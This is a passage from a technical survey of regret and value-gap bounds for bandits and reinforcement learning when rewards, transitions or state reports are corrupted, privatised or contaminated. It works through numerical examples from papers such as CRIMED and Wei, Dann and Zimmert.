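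Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that an unlimited budget doesn't always force linear regret. In their model the arms falsify their own contexts, like sellers who exaggerate how relevant their products are, and each wants only to be chosen as often as possible. Standard algorithms, including the one by Ding and colleagues, have linear regret at every equilibrium because all the arms look equally good. But a learner can permanently drop any arm whose rewards fall too far short of what its reported contexts imply. The threat of being dropped limits regret to order dK²√(KT) with K arms, if the best arm always leads by a fixed margin. That threat wouldn't deter an adversary that only wants the learner to fail.

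### Certificates are bounds in the other direction

Some work on false state reports proves lower bounds on the reward a given policy will earn under any permitted attack. These bounds, called certificates, differ from regret lower bounds, which limit how well any algorithm can do.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, assume a limit on the total size of the false changes over an episode. They add random noise to each report before the policy acts on it, which makes the policy less sensitive to small changes, and then calculate a lower bound on its risk-adjusted return. Training the policy to avoid risk raised this bound at first, but too much caution lowered it again.

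Zhang and colleagues prove a simpler guarantee. Let D be the largest total variation distance between a policy's action probabilities in a true state and those in any permitted false report of it. An attack then lowers the policy's value by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × D.

A policy that ignores its reports has D = 0 and loses nothing to the attack, though it may not earn much even without one. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 182 and no policy can earn more than 10, so the guarantee is informative only if D is below about 0.055.

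*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "regret" to mean a value gap rather than cumulative regret. It trains one policy to minimise the largest such gap over all adversary strategies.

A certificate can still match a regret lower bound. On the ten-item belt, "always left" is certain to average 5 per shift whatever the adversary reports, and no policy can be certified to do better, because the adversary can report every item as red.

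## What if the observations are noisy but still informative?

An adversary that picks every state report can make an agent's regret grow in proportion to T. Random noise usually does less harm. If a fixed random rule scrambles each observation, as in the flipped-reward example, the agent can still learn the truth by averaging over many observations, though it loses more reward while learning. The best-understood case is noise that people add on purpose to protect their privacy.

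### Privacy as a noisy channel

*Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2020) considers a service, such as an investment adviser, that learns from T users in turn, with one episode per user. The service sends a policy to the user's device, which follows it for H steps using the user's true states. The device then randomly scrambles its record of the episode and sends back only the scrambled version.

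The scrambling satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two records x and x′ and any set Y of possible messages,

P(message in Y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(message in Y | x′).

When ε is small, all records produce nearly the same messages, so a message reveals little about the user. A device with one bit to report can meet the condition by flipping it with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1). The flip probability of 0.45 in the earlier example corresponds to ε = 0.2.

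The definition of local privacy limits how much a message may reveal but sets no minimum, so a device that sends only fair coin tosses satisfies it for every ε. Lower bounds for local privacy therefore apply to any noise that meets the definition, even if an adversary chose it. The upper bounds assume that the service has chosen a good way to scramble the data.

The device acts on true states, so the service could match the clean benchmark if it knew the environment, and all its regret comes from slow learning. The service would do much worse if the noise came before the action. Garcelon and colleagues point out that regret proportional to T is unavoidable under ordinary differential privacy, even in contextual bandits, because actions can't depend on the user's current state.

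### Why this noise multiplies regret

A private channel shrinks the KL divergence between any two environments. If P and Q are the distributions of a user's record in the two environments, and P′ and Q′ are the distributions of the message, then

KL(P′‖Q′) ≤ [(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)]² · KL(P‖Q).

Asoodeh and Zhang proved this inequality in 2024. At ε = 0.2 the factor in front is about 0.01, so a message carries at most 1% of the evidence in the record, and T messages carry no more evidence than T/100 clean observations. The flipped-reward example had the same loss of evidence, which raised the worst-case regret tenfold.

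The noise multiplies regret because it scrambles every message equally, from first to last. An adversary with a fixed corruption budget eventually exhausts it, so the damage adds to the regret the learner would have had anyway. Joint differential privacy, a weaker kind of privacy, also adds to regret rather than multiplying it. Under this rule, the service sees the true records but must not let one user's data show in what it recommends to others. Garcelon and colleagues quote a lower bound of order H√(SAT) + 1/ε. At ε = 0.2 the second term is 5, which is negligible over many episodes.

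For local privacy, they proved the first lower bound in reinforcement learning:

regret of order at least H√(SAT) / min(e^ε − 1, 1).

At ε = 0.2, this lower bound is 4.5 times the bound without privacy. The paper's algorithm, which adds random noise to counts of visits and rewards, has regret of order H³S²A√T/ε, ignoring logarithms. Both bounds grow as √T, but they depend very differently on H, S and A. In a simulation with only two states, two actions and two steps, the algorithm's regret at ε = 0.2 still looked almost linear after 100 million episodes, although its average loss per episode was falling.

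### The cost of hiding the state

Part of the difference came from a lower bound that was too low. Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, first settles the one-step case, a contextual bandit with S contexts. The lowest regret that any algorithm and any ε-private channel can guarantee is of order

min(T, √(max(S, e^ε + 1) · SAT · (e^ε + 1)) / (e^ε − 1)),

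up to constants and a factor of √(log A). When ε is small, this is about S√(AT)/ε. The rate without privacy is √(SAT), so privacy multiplies regret by about √S/ε, whereas the earlier lower bound had only 1/ε.

The extra √S arises because the message has to hide the user's context as well as the reward. Suppose that two worlds differ only in the reward of one action in one context, by Δ. Only one user in S has that context, so the total variation distance between the records in the two worlds is at most Δ/S. A second inequality of Asoodeh and Zhang bounds the divergence between the messages by

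4 · (e^ε − 1)²/e^ε · TV²,

which is of order ε²Δ²/S². Without privacy, the divergence per user would be of order Δ²/S, because the learner could set aside everyone with a different context. With privacy it can't tell whom to set aside. It therefore has S times less evidence, on top of the usual loss, and √S times more regret.

Richard's matching algorithm shows how weak the signal becomes. The device starts with a list of zeros, one per context, and changes the entry for the user's own context to 1 if the reward was 1. Before sending the list, it keeps a 1 with probability ½ and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With 100 contexts and ε = 0.2, a message contains about 45 ones, and a reward of 1 raises the chance of a 1 in the user's entry only from 45% to 50%. The list needs only S entries instead of SA because the service's policy already determines the action in each context,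 so the device doesn't have to report it.

For 100 contexts, 10 actions and 10 million users, the formula gives these figures, ignoring constants:

| ε | Order of regret | Compared with no privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.7 million | 67 times |
| 1 | 1.1 million | 11 times |
| 3 | 240,000 | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 101,000 | 1.01 times |
| No privacy | 100,000 | 1 |

Privacy costs almost nothing once e^ε exceeds the number of contexts, which here happens at ε of about 4.6.

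However, the lower and upper bounds have very different constants. The lower bound has a constant of 1/32, which reduces the first figure to about 210,000, or 2% of the maximum possible regret. The upper bound has a constant of 16 and a factor of √(log A), and at ε = 0.2 it falls below the trivial bound of T only after about 2.7 billion users. So the theorem establishes how regret grows with S, A, T and ε, but allows a wide range for its actual size in this example.

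### Longer episodes

For episodes of more than one step, Richard turns the hard contextual bandit into an MDP. The first state serves as the context, and the agent's action there leads to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives no reward. The agent can't leave either state, so a wrong first action affects the whole episode and the bandit bound grows by a factor of H. For small ε, the lower bound is of order HS√(AT)/ε.

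Garcelon and colleagues used a tree of states in which the agent chooses which leaf to reach, and one action at one leaf is slightly better than the rest. This amounts to a bandit with SA arms. Because the agent chooses the leaf, it knows which leaf each message is about, so the context is never hidden from it.

Richard's upper bound for small ε is of order H²S²√(AT)/ε, ignoring logarithms. It improves on the earlier bound by a factor of H√A, partly because the device reports only one randomly chosen step of the episode, so each report needs less noise.

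The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of HS. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, the lower bound drops below the maximum possible regret after about 2.5 million episodes, and the upper bound does so after about 2.5 trillion, again ignoring constants. Since each episode involves a different user, no service could run 2.5 trillion episodes.

It seems more likely that the algorithm is wasteful than that the problem is this hard. Without privacy, the regret for contextual bandits and MDPs differs only by a factor of H, and Richard considers it natural to conjecture that the same holds with privacy. The algorithm estimates the whole transition kernel from scrambled messages, and both papers suggest that any algorithm doing so must incur extra regret. One that learned the values of actions directly might avoid this, but nobody has a good enough analysis of such an algorithm.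 For weak privacy the upper bound is clearly loose, because it tends to H²S²√(AT) as ε grows, whereas the true rate without privacy is H√(SAT).

### When the noise level varies

A service that designs its own privacy channel knows how noisy it is, but other learners may not. Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, give the example of a website that learns which advertisement to show from click records, some of which are wrong because of logging errors or browser settings. In their bandit model, each of K actions has a loss of 0 or 1 in each round, and an adversary may choose these losses. The learner sees only the loss of the action it took, which may have been randomly flipped. They measure regret against the best single action, using the true losses.

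If the flip probability q is constant and below ½, the regret is of order √(KT)/(1 − 2q), ignoring logarithms, whether or not the learner knows q. As in the flipped-reward example, flipping with constant probability preserves the ranking of the actions, so the learner can treat the reports as true losses.

Resler and Mansour then let the noise vary by drawing q uniformly between 0 and ½ in each round. A learner that sees q can ignore the noisiest reports, and its regret is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). It can't achieve a better rate, because the adversary can give all actions the same loss except in the noisiest rounds, where 1 − 2q is below some threshold θ. There are about θT such rounds, and the regret in them is of order √(KθT)/θ, as long as this doesn't exceed θT. The two quantities are equal at θ = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives the stated rate.

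If the learner doesn't see q, its regret can be linear in T. Resler and Mansour prove this with two actions:

- The good action has a loss of 1 with probability ¼, whatever the noise. Its reports are wrong a quarter of the time on average, so it produces a report of 1 with probability ¼ · ¾ + ¾ · ¼ = ⅜.
- The bad action has a loss of 0 when q is below ¼ and a loss of 1 otherwise, so it loses ½ on average. In the quieter half of the rounds, 1 in 8 of its reports is a false 1. In the noisier half, 5 in 8 are a true 1. It therefore also produces a report of 1 with probability ½ · ⅛ + ½ · ⅝ = ⅜.

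The reports from the two actions look identical, and the learner loses at least T/8 on average. For two actions and a million rounds, the rates compare as follows:

| Noise | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| None | 1,400 |
| q = ¼ in every round, known or unknown | 2,800 |
| q varies and the learner sees it | 12,600 |
| q varies and the learner doesn't see it | at least 125,000 |

The average flip probability is ¼ in each of the last three rows. The linear regret depends on the adversary setting the losses after it has seen the noise. If the losses were independent of the noise, a learner that never saw q would face reports that are wrong a quarter of the time, and the second row would apply. Varying noise is dangerous when it selectively hides bad outcomes, as when a sensor tends to fail in the conditions where mistakes do the most harm.

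### When arbitrary values replace some of the rewards

*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* considers corruption that, unlike flipping, can produce implausible reports. Beekeepers compare treatments against varroa mites by counting the dead mites by hand. Under the usual random model, counts averaging 100 would have a standard deviation of about 10, but one published experiment had a standard deviation above 200. Some of those counts may be wrong, and nobody knows by how much.

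*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* assumes that the learner sees the true reward with probability 1 − η and otherwise sees a value drawn from an arbitrary distribution, which may be unbounded and may differ between arms. The contamination rate η is below ½, and regret is calculated from the true rewards.

Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, prove a lower bound for this model. It applies to any algorithm that keeps its number of wrong pulls below every power of T, on every problem and under any contamination. In the worst case, such an algorithm must eventually pull each inferior arm at least about

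(log T)/D times,

where D measures how different the arm can be made to look from a winning one. To find D, take every contaminated version of the arm's rewards and every contaminated version of the rewards of an arm at least as good as the best. D is the smallest KL divergence between the two. Each pull costs the arm's gap Δ, so the regret from that arm is at least about Δ(log T)/D. With η = 0 this is the classical lower bound for bandits.

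Unlike the privacy factor, D can be exactly zero. For example, suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45, and an adversary replaces one report in 11 with a 0 for the better arm or a 1 for the worse one. The better arm's reported reward is then 1 with probability 0.55 × 10/11 = 0.5, and the worse arm's is 1 with probability 0.45 × 10/11 + 1/11 = 0.5.

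So replacing 9% of the reports removes all the information about which arm is better. Flipping reports with probability 0.45, which amounts to replacing 90% of them with fair coin tosses, leaves some. The coin tosses treat both arms alike, whereas this adversary knows which arm is better and moves the two in opposite directions. For rewards of 0 or 1, the gap that remains visible is

(1 − η)Δ − η.

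The first term is the true gap after dilution, and the second is the amount the adversary can subtract from it. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* gives a version for two-valued rewards with standard deviation σ. The visible gap there is roughly (1 − η)Δ − 2ησ, so the adversary can hide more of the true gap when rewards are noisier.

The same thing can happen with any two reward distributions P and Q whose total variation distance is at most η/(1 − η). A distribution that could be a contaminated version of both must contain a share 1 − η of each. The smallest quantity that contains both has a total of (1 − η)(1 + TV), which must not exceed 1. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, this gives the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues derive:

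Δ_min = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The threshold is 0.025 at 1% contamination, 0.28 at 10% and 1.1 at 30%, and it goes to infinity as η approaches ½.

Above the threshold, regret still grows only like log T, but the multiple can be enormous. At 10% contamination their formula gives:

| True gap Δ | D without contamination | D with 10% contamination | Increase in the pulls needed |
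|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.013 | about 10 times |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | about 400 times |
| 0.28 or less | up to 0.039 | 0 | no number is enough |

A very large gap doesn't remove the problem either. Without contamination, a learner can dismiss a terrible arm almost at once, but here any single report might be false, however extreme it is. D can't exceed (1 − 2η) · log((1 − η)/η). At η = 0.1 this limit is about 1.76, so the learner needs at least about 0.57 log T pulls of even the worst arm.

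Below the threshold, the adversary can make both arms look the same whichever is better, so by the two-world argument the learner's regret averages TΔ/2. At 10% contamination and a gap just under 0.28, that is about 0.14T. For small η, the unavoidable regret is about 1.25ηT, which is proportional to the expected number of false reports. Contamination can therefore multiply the regret from wide gaps and add regret proportional to ηT when the gap is narrow enough for the adversary to hide.

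The algorithm CRIMED matches the lower bound exactly in the long run for Gaussian rewards with known variance, provided every gap exceeds the threshold. It estimates each arm's reward by the median of its reports, which a few extreme values can't move far. In one test, Agrawal and colleagues used three arms with average rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and replaced 1% of the reports with values around 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of a standard algorithm that relied on averages grew linearly, while CRIMED's grew logarithmically. The median works for Gaussian rewards because it equals the mean when a distribution is symmetric. For asymmetric rewards the two differ, and the best achievable regret is still unknown.

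CRIMED also requires a known upper bound on η that is below ½. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret without one. At η = ½, the adversary can make any two arms look identical by replacing half of each arm's observations with draws from the other. Without a known bound, an algorithm must handle corruption rates arbitrarily close to ½.

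## What does a limited amount of corruption cost?

An adversary with a corruption budget C can choose which observations to corrupt, whereas random contamination affects them by chance. The budget eventually runs out, and the learner can then recover. The damage depends mainly on how much regret each unit of corruption can add.

### Hiding the better of two arms

Suppose two arms have average rewards of ½ + Δ/2 and ½ − Δ/2, and a coin toss decides which is which. In every round, the adversary shifts the reported rewards so that both arms average ½. This changes each arm's reward by Δ/2, so the budget lasts for 2C/Δ rounds. Until then the reports carry no information about which arm is better, and the learner loses Δ/2 per round on average. Its average regret is therefore at least

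(2C/Δ) × (Δ/2) = C,

provided T is at least 2C/Δ.

The gap cancels out because a narrower gap means less regret per mistake but also takes less corruption per round to hide. The argument holds even if the learner knows C. It holds for both weak and strong adversaries because the adversary changes both arms by the same amount and doesn't need to see which one the learner pulls.

### More arms, and an adversary that waits

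With K arms, a strong adversary can force regret of order KC, the bound by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier. To see why, suppose one arm, picked at random, always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary reports 0 the first C times the learner pulls the good arm. The learner sees only zeros until it has pulled that arm C times, so its choices until then can't depend on which arm is good.

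To rule out an arm, the learner has to pull it more than C times. By the time the i-th arm reaches C pulls, the learner has made at least (i − 1)C pulls of other arms. Averaged over which arm is good, the regret is at least

C × (0 + 1 + … + (K − 1))/K = (K − 1)C/2,

provided T is at least KC. With 10 arms and C = 100, this is 450. A learner that knows C and tries each arm 101 times in turn loses about 455, so the bound is nearly exact. Bogunovic and colleagues use the same construction, with one arm for each of d features, to prove a bound of order dC for linear bandits.

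A weak adversary has to falsify the good arm's reward in every round, so its budget of 100 runs out after 100 rounds. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Tajdini et al., 2024) notes that a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits achieves regret of order √(KT) + C against weak adversaries, whereas the best possible rate against strong ones is √(KT) + KC.

For linear bandits, the optimal regret rates are d√T + √d·C against weak corruption and d√T + dC against strong corruption, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 features and C = 1,000, the corruption terms are 10,000 and 100,000. The rate for weak corruption requires a randomised learner. If the learner is deterministic, even a weak adversary can predict the next action and falsify only that action's reward, which forces regret of order dC.

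A learner that knows C can allow for corruption when deciding which arms to drop. Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm works in epochs of roughly doubling length and drops an arm only if it looks worse than the best by more than noise and corruption could explain. In the simpler case of K separate arms, each pulled m/K times in an epoch of m rounds, the adversary can shift one arm's average by at most KC/m. Apart from the effect of noise, a suboptimal arm that is kept has a gap of this order, so it adds regret of order KC over the next 2m rounds. There are about log₂ T epochs, so the total extra regret is of order KC log T.

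### Corrupted episodes in an MDP

In an MDP, each combination of a state and an action can play the role of an arm. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP*, study an adversary that corrupts C whole episodes, altering rewards and transitions. Their algorithm knows C and has regret of order

√(SAT) + S²A + CSA,

ignoring logarithms, and they give a corresponding lower bound. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 million episodes, the first two terms are 100,000 each, while every corrupted episode adds about 1,000. Corrupting one episode in 100,000 therefore adds as much regret as the usual √(SAT) term.

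An adversary can force regret of order CSA by falsifying only the rewards. The tree of states in Garcelon and colleagues' lower bound amounts to a bandit with about SA arms, each a combination of leaf and action. If the adversary reports a reward of 0 the first C times the agent tries the good combination, the same counting argument gives regret of order CSA. Letting the adversary alter transitions as well doesn't raise the order of the bound.

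*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound for an adversary that alters only the transitions. The agent knows the rewards, which add up to at most 1 per episode. After seeing the agent's action, the adversary changes the probabilities of the next state, and the agent actually moves to a state drawn from the altered probabilities. The amount of corruption is the largest relative change in the probability of any next state.

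Their hard MDP has four states. From the first, the agent moves to a decision state with probability 1/H at each step, whatever it does. There it chooses among d actions. The right action leads to a goal state with probability ¾ and the others with probability ¼, so a wrong choice loses ½. The right action may differ from step to step. Whenever the agent picks it, the adversary lowers the probability of reaching the goal from ¾ to ¼. This uses 2 units of budget because it triples the probability of failure.

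The adversary can do this C/2 times for each step. The agent therefore faces a separate bandit problem at each step, with d arms and C/2 hidden successes. For any d ≥ 2 and H ≥ 3, Ye and colleagues prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least

(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64

on some such MDP, even if it knows C, provided T is at least of order dCH + H². With d = 10, H = 10 and C = 100, the bound is 112.5, and the proof requires about 32,000 episodes so that the agent reaches the decision state often enough at each step.

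The factor H comes partly from the definition of C, which limits the total corruption at each step of the episode separately, so the adversary may apply up to HC over all H steps. Relative to this total, the regret is of order d per unit of corruption, the same as in a linear bandit. In linear MDPs with d features, the corruption term in the regret of the paper's algorithm is also of order dCH, up to logarithms. The algorithm gives less weight to transitions with high uncertainty, where false data would do the most harm. However, it must search through every candidate model, which is impractical for a large class.

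### When the learner doesn't know C

The defences so far use C to set their level of caution. Bogunovic and colleagues show what can happen to a learner that doesn't know C. In their example, arm 1 always gives a reward of ¼, while arm 2 gives ⅛ in world A and ⅜ in world B, so each pull of the wrong arm loses ⅛ in either world.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R when there is no corruption. In world A it can then pull arm 2 at most 8R times. In world B, a strong adversary lowers the report from ⅜ to ⅛ whenever the learner pulls arm 2. Each false report uses ¼ of budget, and 8R of them use 2R. The learner sees exactly what it would see in world A, so it still pulls arm 2 at most 8R times, but now arm 2 is the better arm. Its regret is at least

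(T − 8R)/8.

With a million rounds and R = 1,000, a corruption budget of C = 2,000 forces regret of at least 124,000. The optimal rate for a learner that knows C gives regret of about 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This rules out many guarantees that would otherwise look reasonable. Suppose an algorithm promises regret of order √T + Tᵃ·Cᵇ for every C. Its regret without corruption is of order √T, so a budget of order √T can force regret proportional to T. The promise can hold only if Tᵃ·(√T)ᵇ is at least of order T, which means that

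a + b/2 ≥ 1.

A bound of √T + C fails this test because a = 0 and b = 1, while √T + C² and √T + C√T both pass.

Liu, Tajdini and colleagues point out that a learner can easily achieve √T + C² by running an algorithm designed for known C with √T as its guess for C. The regret is of order √T if the true C is smaller than the guess, and if it is larger, C² exceeds T and the bound holds trivially. A learner can also guess higher and accept more regret when nobody attacks. With a guess of T^(3/4), regret stays of order T^(3/4) for every C up to that level. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for a learner that assumes no corruption.

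Bogunovic and colleagues tested their algorithm for unknown C on 50 arms with five features, for 40,000 rounds with C = 150. Its average regret was similar to that of two standard algorithms. But in the worst two of ten runs, the standard algorithms' regret kept growing linearly, while the robust algorithm's levelled off.

The attack works because the learner rarely pulls arm 2, so the adversary can falsify every report from it with a limited amount of corruption. In some contextual problems, the contexts vary enough that the learner gathers information about every feature without deliberately exploring. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that a learner that always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward then has regret of order √(dT) + C log T against a strong adversary, again ignoring some logarithms. The learner does not need to know C. If the contexts vary too little, the bound becomes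 very large.

### How one algorithm gets √T + C anyway

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an algorithm for tabular MDPs that has regret of order √T + C without knowing C, when the adversary can alter both rewards and transitions. This is compatible with the condition a + b/2 ≥ 1 because the adversary is weak. It chooses the corruption for an episode using only earlier episodes, and C counts the largest change across all states and actions, including those the agent doesn't visit.

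In world B, if the learner spreads its few pulls of arm 2 randomly over the million rounds, a weak adversary has to falsify that arm's reward in every round. This uses a budget of 250,000 instead of 2,000. A bound of √T + C then allows regret of about 251,000, so the 124,000 the learner loses does not violate the bound.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm runs several copies of a learner, each with a different guess for C, and picks one at random in each episode. An adversary that must act before the pick can't target a particular copy, so a copy that runs in 1% of episodes meets about 1% of the corruption on average. Comparing the copies' rewards can then reveal that a guess was too low. A strong adversary, which acts after the pick, could concentrate its corruption on the episodes that run a particular copy.

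The guarantee is harder to achieve in large problems. For linear MDPs, Wei and colleagues get regret of order √T + C only with an algorithm that would take too long to run. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)T). With a million episodes and C = 2,000, these rates are about 3,000 and 45,000.

### When the corruption term grows like √C

Some bounds for bandits with a fixed gap Δ grow only like the square root of C. For K arms, Ito proves a lower bound of order

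K/Δ + √(CK/Δ),

and an earlier algorithm matches it up to a factor of log T. As in the expert-advice problem, Ito measures regret on the changed losses, which the learner actually incurs.

The square root comes from an attack that narrows the gap without closing it. A budget of C lets the adversary do this for about C/Δ rounds. It narrows the gap to √(KΔ/C), the hardest size for a learner with that many rounds. The learner then has the usual worst-case regret for C/Δ rounds, of order √(KC/Δ).

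With 10 arms, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the adversary can narrow the gap from 0.1 to about 0.03 for 10,000 rounds. The learner then often picks the wrong arm, and its regret on the changed losses is of order 300. If the adversary had only falsified the reports, each of these mistakes would add 0.1 to the regret instead of 0.03, and the total would be of order 1,000, the same as C. The lower rate for changed losses therefore doesn't apply to false reports. Wei and colleagues measure regret on true values, so their gap-dependent bound of min(1/Δ, √T) + C is linear in C.

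Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, show that corruption can make a narrow gap expensive even when it would otherwise be harmless. In some linear bandits, a few informative actions reveal everything the learner needs to know, so regret without corruption grows like log T with a moderate factor, however narrow the smallest gap Δ_min is. For such problems they prove that, when C and T are large enough, an adversary that changes the loss vector itself can force regret of order

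min(√T, √(C/Δ_min)).

The algorithm's corruption term grows like √C/Δ_min^(129/256), ignoring its dependence on the numbers of actions and features. The lower bound has an exponent of 128/256 on the gap Δ_min, so the two powers of Δ_min differ by a factor of only about 1.06 when the gap is one millionth.

Even the √C rate can fail if there are infinitely many actions. Zhao and Tan construct a two-dimensional problem in which actions close to the best one have gaps that shrink faster than their distance from it. When C = √T, regret in this problem is at least of order C^(2/3). For a million rounds, C is 1,000, so C^(2/3) is 100, compared with about 32 for √C.

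### Rewards that change from round to round

In the linear bandits above, the true reward of each action has a fixed average. Di and Gu allow the true reward vector to change arbitrarily in every round, while a strong adversary also falsifies the reward reports. The benchmark is the best single action. The two kinds of change can't be treated as one, because only the false reports can depend on which action the learner picked.

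The best earlier upper bound on regret, by Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, was √(d³T) + dC. Di and Gu reduce it to √(dT log K) + dC for K actions, up to logarithmic factors. The corruption term matches the lower bound of order dC. Their algorithm limits how far one observation can move the estimate for each action, so the adversary gains little by waiting for a rarely used action.

For an infinite set of actions, applying the algorithm to a fine grid gives regret of order d√T + dC. Corruption therefore adds regret of the same order whether the true rewards are fixed or keep changing. However, the number of actions in the grid is exponential in d, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm with this rate.

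### Which bounds concern false reports?

| Source | What the adversary changes | When it acts | Corruption term | Regret measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Reward reports only | After the action | dC | True rewards |
| Di and Gu | Reward reports only | After the action | dC | True rewards |
| Ye and colleagues | Transitions | After the action | dCH | Values under the true transitions |
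| Wei and colleagues | Rewards and transitions | Before the episode | C, omitting S, A and H | Values in the uncorrupted MDP |
| Ito | The losses themselves | Before the action | √(CK/Δ) | Changed losses |
| Zhao and Tan | The loss vector itself | Before the action | √(C/Δ_min) | Changed losses |

None of these bounds covers false state reports.

### When corruption grows with T

A fixed corruption budget C matters less as T grows. But if the adversary can falsify a fraction η of all rewards by up to 1 each, C equals ηT, and the lower bound of order C is linear in T.

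A strong adversary multiplies this bound by the number of arms. With 10 arms and 1% of the rewards false, the bound (K − 1)C/2 implies an average loss of at least 0.045 per round, when the best arm's reward is 1 per round. In the MDP with 100 states and 10 actions, CSA is of order T once the adversary corrupts one episode in a thousand. Even over a long run, an algorithm with regret of order √T + C is therefore useful only when corruption is rare.

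### Learning from a corrupted dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, so the relevant loss is the value gap of the policy it chooses. Corruption sets a lower bound on this gap, and a larger dataset can't reduce that bound if the corrupted fraction stays the same.

Suppose a large dataset contains equally many rewards from each of ten arms, and the adversary may falsify 1% of them. One arm, picked at random, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others do so with probability 0.5. The adversary uses its full 1% on the better arm, changing a tenth of that arm's recorded rewards from 1 to 0, so all ten arms look the same. The agent then picks the better arm only a tenth of the time and loses an average of 0.09 per decision.

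Collecting the data differently wouldn't solve the problem. At least one arm must account for a tenth of the data or less, and if that is the better arm, the adversary can hide at least as large a gap. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a general version for MDPs with d features and H steps. If an adversary can corrupt a fraction η of the dataset, the unavoidable value gap is of order

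dHη,

even if the learner chooses how to collect the data. The paper contrasts this with classical robust statistics, where the error in estimating an average from corrupted data need not grow with the dimension. In reinforcement learning, the adversary can concentrate on one of d tasks and raise the contamination there to about dη. The paper's algorithms nearly match the bound in d and η.

Later work measures corruption by its total amount instead of the fraction of data corrupted. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives an algorithm that is given the total corruption ζ in a dataset of n episodes. In linear MDPs, corruption adds at most order dζ/n to the algorithm's value gap, ignoring other factors. This term matches the known lower bound. The result requires the dataset to cover the situations that the best policy would encounter.

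In these two papers, the adversary corrupts the recorded data. Ye and colleagues also prove an offline lower bound for an adversary that alters the real transitions during data collection. The unavoidable value gap is of order C/(T × coverage), where coverage measures how well the dataset distinguishes possible models. In linear MDPs, coverage is typically of order 1/d, so the gap is again of order dC/T. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of H, and they leave open whether that factor is necessary.

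### Rewards with rare large values

The examples so far used rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards can occasionally be very large, a small fraction of false reports can hide much more. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies this case for Q-learning's value estimates. In its setting, true rewards have bounded averages and a variance of at most σ², and each reported reward is false with probability η. False rewards can be arbitrarily large, but transitions are not corrupted.

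The paper's algorithm is nearly as accurate as ordinary Q-learning, apart from an added error of order √η that doesn't depend on how large the false rewards are. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this term's dependence on η, σ and the discount factor γ.

An example with two possible worlds shows where the square root comes from. In world A, an action always gives a reward of 0, but with probability η the adversary reports σ/√η instead. In world B, the action really gives σ/√η with probability η and 0 otherwise, and the adversary changes nothing. The reported rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, but the true average reward is 0 in A and σ√η in B. With 1% false reports this difference is 0.1σ, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05σ in one of the worlds. If the action is available at every step and γ = 0.9, the error in its long-run value is ten times larger.

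An error in an estimated value can lead to a worse policy, though it doesn't always. Suppose a second action always gives 0.05σ. The first action gives 0.05σ more than that in world B and 0.05σ less in world A. If a coin toss picks the world, the agent loses 0.025σ per step on average whichever action it prefers, or 0.25σ in total at γ = 0.9. More data doesn't reduce this loss, because the reports are the same in both worlds.

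## How do these limits compare with learning under partial observability?

An agent in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) must act without knowing its true state, as must an agent that receives false state reports. Many lower bounds for POMDPs therefore also apply to corrupted observations, but they use a different benchmark and assume that no adversary adapts the observations to the agent.

A POMDP has S hidden states, A actions and O possible observations. At each step, the hidden state produces an observation with fixed probabilities, and the agent chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The agent does not initially know the transition or observation probabilities.

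Regret in a POMDP is measured against the same-view benchmark, the best policy that knows all these probabilities but sees only the observations. If the colour sensor on the conveyor belt errs 10% of the time, an arm that makes the best use of it has zero POMDP regret, although it loses 1 per shift against the clean benchmark.

A regret bound can also look better than it is when the benchmark is a policy without memory. In *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, against the best policy that uses the whole history. An earlier algorithm had regret of order √T, but only against the best memoryless policy. As Xiong and colleagues point out, the gap between these benchmarks generally grows in proportion to T, so the algorithm with the smaller bound may earn less reward.

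### The combination lock

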